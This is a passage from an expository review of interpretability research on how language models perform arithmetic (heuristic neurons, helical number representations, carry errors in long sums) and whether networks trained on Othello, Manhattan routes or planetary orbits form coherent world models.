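Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the problem. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of 158 and the thirty other numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two inputs, for example to 226 being even, and often pass information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers. Suppose that further neurons favour results that end in 8 and results between 140 and 160. Then 158 gets the highest total because it is the only number that all of these neurons favour,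 even though none of them favours it alone.

The researchers sorted the neurons into five types by looking at what activated them:

| Type | What activates the neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | First number is even |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | Result has a 6 in the tens place |
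| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | Favours 0 in subtraction |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

A program then compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems a given rule should pick out. If at least 60% matched, the neuron counted as matching the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers) matched at least one rule. The threshold is fairly loose, and the researchers concede that they chose categories that people find easy to recognise. So although most of the important neurons resemble readable rules, the rules may not describe them completely.

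Ablation gives better evidence that the rules produce the model's answers. The researchers first removed one heuristic type at a time, such as all neurons that respond to an even first number. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. The model still answered most problems correctly without any one type. Some neurons do not fire on every problem their rule covers, and each problem draws on several rules, which can make up for a missing one.

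For each problem, the researchers then listed the rules that should apply and removed the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed an equal number of neurons whose rules did not apply. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the researchers could predict from a problem's numbers alone which neurons the model would need to solve it.

Wrong answers do not seem to come from missing rules. In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right and 50 that it got wrong, the failures had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The difference and the sample are both small, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits a mechanism in which many weak signals add up and a wrong number occasionally gets the highest total.

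The researchers also examined Pythia during training, from step 23,000, the first checkpoint they judged good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. In the small modular-addition networks, by contrast, the Clock replaced memorised answers during training. However, the finished Pythia model got only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right, so its training may not show how a model learns to add reliably.

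### Numbers on a helix

The small networks that learned modular addition placed numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar circles in three models trained on general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction in front of each sum. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. (GPT-J's score is far above the 23% in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, but the numbers were smaller and the prompt more helpful.)

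Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the vectors in GPT-J's residual stream for different numbers. Parts of the vector repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, while another part rose steadily with the size of the number. They combined these in one formula:

vector(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The nine values in square brackets depend only on the number a, and the matrix C turns them into a vector in the residual stream. A point that moves round a circle while it climbs along a line traces a helix. Here four circles share one line. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 100 gives a number's approximate position between 0 and 99.

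To check that the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 67 instead of 58 + 67. They then inserted a vector for 58 and measured how much the score for 125 rose. Over many such sums, the model's own vector raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the most effective layer, and a vector rebuilt from the nine values of the helix raised it by 7.21. For comparison, they also rebuilt the vector from nine directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, whatever their shape. That vector raised the score by 6.13, and one rebuilt from a ninth-degree polynomial raised it by only 3.09.

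A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which is evidence against the formula being flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the calculation seems to have four stages:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
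2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the two helices into a helix for the sum, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read the new helix and raise the scores of the answers that match it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. The evidence does not fully support the name. They show that a helix for the sum appears at the last token and that the model uses it, but they could not isolate the step that creates it. They suspect that the model creates it with the same trigonometric identities as the small network. Their suspicion may be wrong, because the Pizza networks also put numbers on circles but combined them differently.

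### Working out 58 + 67

As in the Clock, the angles add up on each circle. For 58 + 67 they are:

| Period | Angle of 58 | Angle of 67 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 216° | 144° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 252° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 208.8° | 241.2° | 90° | It is 25 more than a multiple of 100 |

Suppose the model scores a candidate c as the Clock would, by adding cos(2π(125 − c)/T) over the four periods T with equal weights. The correct answer, 125, gets the maximum score of 4, and its neighbours 124 and 126 get about 1.1. But 25 also gets 4, because a difference of 100 is a whole number of turns on every circle. The model therefore cannot use this score to distinguish 125 from 25, however precisely it reads the circles.

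The linear part of the helix distinguishes 125 from 25, which the circular parts can't do. On the line, 58 and 67 add up to 125, and even a quite inaccurate reading rules out 25. The numbers being added are all below 100, so they don't have this ambiguity. GPT-J may also have another way to tell the two answers apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons near the output raise and lower the scores of answers in a pattern that repeats every 200 numbers. On a circle with that period, 25 and 125 lie opposite each other.

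Representing numbers along a straight line would not, on its own, be precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line very closely to GPT-J's number vectors, but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums with totals below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

The equal-weight scores also suggest which errors are likely. After 125 and 25, the highest scores go to 115 and 135, at 3.8 each, because a difference of 10 changes only the circle with period 100. GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% exactly ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, which is when a forgotten carry could cause them. They suspect that the errors arise in the final stage, when the model converts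 the helix into an answer.

The helix does not capture everything that GPT-J knows about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test on other tasks:

| Task | Model's own vector | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part only | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
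| Solve x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation whose solution is a. GPT-J's vectors must therefore contain information that GPT-J uses for these tasks and that the helix formula omits.

A bigger reservation is that the clearest evidence for the helix account comes from GPT-J, which gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Llama3.1-8B gets nearly all of them right and also represents its inputs as helices, but a helix for the sum explains less of what happens at its last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified or additional methods, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

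### Approximate size and last digit

Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, show two parallel paths for addition. In a sum such as 36 + 59, one path deals with the last digits. A feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 in the last place activates a feature that favours answers ending in 5. The other path estimates the size of the answer and favours numbers in the low to mid nineties, so 95 is the only answer that fits both.

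The last-digit path resembles a small lookup table. The feature for answers ending in 5 receives input from the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8, and so on. The resulting features combine into more precise ones, such as a feature for answers that start with 51. The model therefore has many narrow rules, but it applies some of them to the results of others, so they form a layered network rather than an unordered bag. Some of these features are also active in text that contains no written sum but where the next number depends on one.

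Addition also shows how easily researchers can mislabel a feature. They could test each feature on every two-digit sum, a complete check that is impossible in most domains, and they found that some labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had labeled the feature for 6 + 9 as one for all sums ending in 5.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

The same neuron can fit both the claim that language models use trigonometry and the claim that they use a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each important neuron in GPT-J as a mixture of waves, and the most common periods were again 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, a neuron might receive the input cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum, and fire only when this value exceeds 0.9. It would fire for every sum that ends in 5 and no others, since even sums that end in 4 or 6 reach only 0.81. Someone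 who plotted its activity would classify it as a last-digit heuristic.

A slower wave produces a range rule. If the input is cos(2π(s − 155)/100) and the threshold is the same, the neuron fires for sums from 148 to 162. It also fires for sums from 48 to 62, unless the linear part of the helix suppresses it there. The heuristics thus describe when neurons fire in response to the information encoded in the helix. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path uses short periods and digit patterns to determine the last digit, while the other uses the line, the slow wave and the range rules to determine the size of the sum.

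The accounts largely describe one kind of mechanism at different levels, but they differ on how the model computes the sum. A true Clock multiplies coordinates, so it uses the same procedure for every pair of numbers. A table of last digits has a separate entry for each pair of digits, which is feasible because there are only a hundred pairs. Either could produce a helix for the sum, and different models may use different methods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* also describes the periodic features as only one part of a broader set of heuristics, which is consistent with the weaker helix results in Llama.

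None of these models has an algorithm for addition in the strict sense, because even the best of them gets some short sums wrong. But the evidence suggests that their rules are less haphazard than the word "heuristics" can imply. Nearly all the rules concern remainders, digits or size, which any correct method would also have to get right.

The heuristics are also fairly compact, much smaller than a table of answers though much larger than column addition. In Llama3-8B, about 3,200 late-layer neurons perform most of the computation for the 90,601 possible additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 300, or about one neuron for every 28 sums.

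### Symbols, words and code

A model might have a separate set of rules for each way of writing a sum. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for such duplication by giving three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and short word problems. Accuracy varied with the format. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

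For each of three formats, Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included less important ones, so the models seem to have a core of shared neurons plus others specific to each format. When they kept only shared neurons in the late layers, addition and subtraction recovered almost completely, provided they drew on the top few hundred per layer. Removing shared neurons quickly disrupted the answers, while removing random neurons had little effect.

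Naganna and colleagues also examined problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that a model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit.

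That conclusion seems too strong, because the copied activity comes from late layers at the final position, where the model already holds much of the answer. The transfer may simply deliver the answer in a form that the rest of the network can read. It shows that the neurons have much the same meaning in each format, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model computed the sum the same way each time.

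The shared neurons' roles also match less closely across formats than the paper's summary suggests. For addition, only 53.9% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B belonged to exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats, and the average for the four operations was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher, since a neuron can belong to several families and keep most of them. The most common families for addition concern the result rather than the inputs, as one would expect if late neurons read from a representation of the sum. The findings support one set of rules for several formats, with additional components for reading each format and some variation in what the shared neurons do.

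### Carries as a matter of degree

When an answer spans several tokens, a language model normally writes the leftmost digits first, so it has to anticipate carries from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet. A person adds from right to left and knows each carry before it is needed. Even the first digit can depend on the last column. For example, 3,499 + 2,500 is 5,999, but 3,499 + 2,501 is 6,000.

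Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, does addition. They gave it 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers, and examined the activations in the final layer as it wrote the digits of each answer. The activations formed ten clusters, one for each possible next digit. Within each cluster, they separated further by whether the carry was 0, 1 or 2.

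The carry also appeared to vary continuously. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential, which is the total of the columns to the right expressed as a fraction of the current column:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is the carry potential, Φ, rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

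Activations for problems with the same column total lay along a continuous thread, roughly in order of Φ. Wrong answers clustered in the gaps between digits. Wen and colleagues infer that the model estimates Φ with some noise and then in effect rounds it down. If the true value is 0.98 and the model estimates 1.02, it wrongly adds a carry, and the digit is one too high.

Much of this account rests on two-dimensional maps of the activations and on probes, which can find information that a model does not use, and it comes from one small model. But it agrees well with the other accounts, since the range rules, the line in the helix and the size path in Claude 3.5 Haiku all represent approximate magnitude. Approximate magnitude is enough to determine most carries, but it is least reliable when the true value is close to a whole number.

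### Sums of up to 100 digits

Frontier models show errors of this kind. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They gave each model 10,000 sums, using 100 random pairs of equal-length numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked leniently, ignoring commas and accepting any response that included the correct answer.

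Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, which it usually did by writing a short program. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result.

The prompt asked for only the answer, so the models showed no working, although some can reason in text that the user doesn't see. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do when they write out each carry. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which were released in 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show the limits of current systems either.

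Bie and colleagues traced most of the mistakes to two causes. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. They counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the result of such a shift, because a match that long would rarely happen by chance. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

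| Model | Digits per token | Errors due to misalignment or close carries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 mainly had trouble with close carries, while the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was misaligned digits. Other mistakes included answers that ran on far too long, some for thousands of digits.

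Misalignment depends partly on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end, so it sometimes did better on a longer sum than on a shorter one. The typical shift was three places in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but one place in the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to tokenise each digit separately. Even so, the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall.

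None of this would affect someone adding in columns. It suggests that the models find matching digits by their approximate position in the text and sometimes pick a neighbouring token by mistake.

Close carries are consistent with a noisy estimate. When a column adds up to 9, the next column's carry potential is between 0.9 and 1, and when it adds up to 10, the carry potential is between 1 and 1.1. These cases are closest to the threshold, where Wen and colleagues' account predicts the most errors. Bie and colleagues looked only at answers, so their results don't show that the frontier models work like Qwen3-4B.

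They did find that the carrying errors behave largely like independent accidents. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened earlier in the sum, and makes no other mistakes. With n close carries, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries. For each model, they set p to match the overall error rate, then checked whether the formula also predicted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. The predictions were close for most models and closest for Gemma. Several models did better than predicted on the final close carry.

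The formula shows how a small error rate per close carry makes longer sums less reliable. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10. An incoming carry changes which pairs count, but not how many, so about 19% of columns are close carries. A sum of two 100-digit numbers therefore has about 19 of them. If the model gets 1% of close carries wrong, its chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%. For 20-digit numbers, with about four close carries, the chance is 96%. To get 99% of 100-digit sums right, the model would need an error rate of about 0.05% per close carry.

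A low score on long sums is therefore weak evidence that a model has only learned rules for familiar cases. There are too many pairs of 100-digit numbers for a model to memorise a useful share of their sums, and a model that gets 18 close carries right before it misses one has learned something that applies well beyond its training examples. Bie and colleagues say that the models have failed to find a reliable implementation of addition, which is accurate if it means that their implementation is unreliable, rather than that they have none. The errors look like those of a general column-by-column method that depends on approximate judgements about position and carries. Such a method can handle numbers of any length, but is more likely to make an error as the number of columns grows.

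## Do language models learn one coherent picture of a domain or many local rules?

Many questions people ask a language model concern a situation with several parts, such as a board position, a city or a running program. The model could derive each answer from a representation of the whole situation, which researchers call a world model. It could also use separate rules that each give a plausible answer but together describe no possible situation. Researchers mostly look for world models in games and maps, where they know the true state at every step.

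### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. Discs can change colour repeatedly, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network received no information about the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves,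 still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then tried to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this internal board by altering it. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones missed), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

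The network encodes the board more simply than this work suggested. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, instead of "black", "white" or "empty". A linear probe then recovered the board with up to 99.6% accuracy. Linear probes had worked less well with the old labels because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a weighted sum cannot compute that exclusive or. With the new labels, the researchers could flip a disc on the internal board by adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer, and the network's predictions followed the altered board as closely as before.

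### The rules behind the board

Finding an accurate board inside the network does not show how the network computes it. The network has too few layers to replay 60 moves one at a time. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board exists only in the later layers, which the early layers at the next move can't access. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer Othello network, which can hardly be replaying the game.

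Researchers who reverse-engineered the eight-layer network in 2024 concluded that it probably computes the board with many independent local rules. For example, one neuron in the second layer fires when the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the internal board towards "yours" at B4, C4 and D4. This is a reasonable guess because a legal move must trap at least one disc, and an adjacent line is a likely candidate, but the move may have trapped discs in a different direction. In that case, the internal board can be wrong until later layers correct it. The neuron covers only these squares, so its rule does not extend to similar lines elsewhere.

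The second half of the task, choosing legal moves from the board, looks much the same. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. Neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move it supports by only 1.5% on average, as expected if many components contribute to each answer. Other neurons respond to the stage of the game regardless of the moves played, perhaps because corners and edges are rarely legal early on.

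The network doesn't always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, it often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions, so it seems to use several methods in parallel.

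This is compatible with the accurate probes and successful edits, because many small rules can produce a correct and usable board just as one procedure can. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish tracking the current state of the world from having a compact principle that explains it. Othello-GPT seems to track the state of the board without having such a principle.

The case for local rules is still incomplete. The researchers traced a few rules in detail and could not exclude a short algorithm working alongside them. Their network also had about 25 million weights, which is a lot for Othello and leaves room for many special cases. But it is unclear whether a transformer could do the job with far fewer. It has to apply even a general rule for trapped lines across the whole board in one forward pass, and may need a separate copy of the rule for each location. Some of the network's size may therefore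 come from the architecture rather than a failure to find a general rule.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Local rules that usually agree can still contradict one another, and a test of single predictions may miss this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all the columns are full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

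Their own tests compare longer continuations. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same sequences of moves can follow them. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

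They applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example contained a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The starts and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes as shortest paths, shortest paths with random variation to imitate traffic, or random walks.

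| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three networks had learned the city by ordinary standards. They produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination, and the first network found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. But when two partial routes led to the same corner and had the same destination, the networks often treated them as if different turns were available.

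Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their program invented a street only when real streets could not account for a route. The map from the random-walk network contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. The researchers then took correct routes and added random mistakes at the same rate as the network's. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips on an otherwise accurate map do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

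This matters when a route includes detours. At each step, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one with a fixed probability. With a 1% chance per step, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged a little under 40 turns, so a 1% chance per turn would put at least one detour in roughly a third of them. The fall to 69% is therefore about what one would see if a single detour were nearly always enough to ruin a route.

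### Training data and the strictness of the tests

The random-walk network handled detours far better. Even with a 50% chance of a detour at each step, 97% of its routes were valid. Shortest-path training data has no examples of what happens after a wrong turn, so training on it doesn't penalize rules that work only along efficient routes.

Othello shows the same contrast between two networks that Li and colleagues trained, one on championship games and the other on random games. Vafa and colleagues tested both. The championship network scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, and most of its games became invalid when as few as 10% of its moves were replaced. The random-games network scored 98% and 100%, and replacing its moves hardly affected it.

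The network trained on random games is also the one that appears to use local rules, yet those rules fit together well enough to track the board consistently over almost any game. A coherent picture of a domain therefore doesn't require a compact algorithm, and evidence of incoherence is not the same as evidence of heuristics.

The random training sets were also much larger. The random-walk network was trained on 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-path network, and the random Othello games outnumbered the championship games by more than a hundred to one. Variety still seems to matter more than quantity. The network trained on shortest paths with traffic had 14 times as many tokens as the one without traffic, and many more weights, but it scored just as poorly. Ordinary text probably falls between the random and non-random data, since people usually write with a purpose but also record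 mistakes, corrections and unusual cases.

The compression test may be too strict, and an experienced taxi driver would probably fail a test of this kind. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counted a single disagreement as failure. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of producing a disagreement, a network would fail about half the time, as the random-walk network did. The 1% cut-off also turns trivial differences into contradictions, such as when a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another. When the researchers raised the cut-off to 10%, the random-walk network's score fell from 50% to 16%.

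These objections weaken the 50% score more than they weaken the case against the shortest-path networks. The detour test has no cut-off and requires only a valid route, and those networks failed it badly.

### From orbits to forces

A model with a good picture of a domain should also learn new tasks in that domain easily. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each described only by the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

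The researchers wanted to know whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They looked at the network's inductive bias, meaning the way it extrapolates from a few examples. They fine-tuned it separately on 100 small datasets, each of which asked for a different simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that already represented these quantities should make similar predictions for similar states. This one often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

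Next they fine-tuned the network to predict force. Its predictions for our solar system were poor, even with 1% of the true forces as training data. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the nearest known examples, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

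Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics and behaved as if a different law of gravity applied to each sample. The evidence for a different law per sample is weaker than it looks, because all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. A formula search on inaccurate predictions is likely to return a different formula each time, so the network may not have followed any law.

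The planets in the main simulation are so light that their masses barely affect their orbits, so no network could work out a planet's mass from positions alone. The researchers partly avoided this problem in the first experiment by scaling the forces within each solar system so that the planet's mass dropped out. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements depend on both masses, and again got a nonsensical formula. The failure to find Newton's law therefore seems genuine.

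The experiment shows that the network learned to predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's concepts in a form that fine-tuning could use, but it leaves open whether the network relies on local rules. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his description is compact and general for a single planet and its sun. A network that had learned something like Kepler's geometry could predict every orbit in the simulation without representing force. Training on positions did not require the network to represent force.

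The same paper reports a more direct finding on Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the full board, the boards often contained errors but still had exactly the right legal next moves. The networks also tended to extrapolate in the same way from different boards that shared the same legal moves. They seem to have represented the information needed to predict the next move more precisely than the rest of the board.

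However, the inductive-bias scores for Othello are hard to interpret. The pretrained transformer scored no better than an untrained one on treating identical boards alike, and worse on telling different boards apart. Yet pretraining helped a lot on natural questions about the board. After further training, the pretrained transformer identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. It had learned something from lists of moves that was useful for new tasks, even if the artificial test did not detect it.

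### Mazes and larger models

Research on mazes provides some evidence that transformers learn a coherent picture. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, searched transformers for features that represent the connections between neighbouring cells. They trained decision trees to identify the features that best indicated each connection. Comparing mazes with and without a connection would also have picked up features for the path, because adding a connection can change the solution. They conclude that the transformers use these features to solve the maze. If so, the transformers rely on an internal map of the maze, but as in Othello, this would not establish what procedure they use to find the path.

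Most of this research concerns small networks trained on one task. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and that the board features were very similar across models. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network. But they trained these models specifically on Othello game records, so the result provides little evidence about the picture of chess, geography or physics that a model forms from general text.

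Vafa and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on a logic puzzle about how three people are seated, which has six possible seating plans. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. A compression test then gave the models two sets of clues that left the same seating plans open and asked whether a further statement was possible. To pass, a model had to answer consistently across both sets on all five statements tried. GPT-4 passed only 21% of the time, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, passed 53% of the time. If the answers were independent, GPT-4's score would correspond to agreement on about 73% of individual statements, which is higher than 21% but still poor for such a small puzzle.

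The orbital study includes a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Within one solar system the masses are fixed, so the force times the squared distance is constant. In the published example, the force at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance is 728, so the constant is 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 657, so the force should be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

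Most of the models' predictions were poor. These models can surely state Newton's law, so they either failed to connect it with a column of unlabelled numbers or failed to carry out hundreds of calculations accurately. The result shows that models can't always use a general law they learned from text when it applies, but it doesn't show that their picture of physics is incoherent. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

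### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) argue that even a network with perfect outputs may have a disorganised internal representation. They studied very small networks that each draw a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates as input and outputting its colour. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms an image, so the researchers could see what every part of the network contributed.

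Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained other networks to draw the same images using gradient descent, the standard method. These networks produced matching images but had a different internal structure. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one weight could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth was open, while leaving the rest of the skull intact. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the image in ways with no clear meaning.

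Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled. Fractured means that the network builds one concept, such as the symmetry of a face, from unrelated pieces, and entangled means that features that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that the same disorder in large models may limit generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning.

The comparison doesn't establish that gradient descent generally produces the worse kind of organisation. Training a network on a single image of a skull doesn't encourage it to represent mouths or symmetry, because the training includes no other skulls. The evolved networks had a long history of related images, and visitors may have favoured those that varied in interesting ways. Language models also train on enormous numbers of related examples, which should encourage them to form shared concepts.

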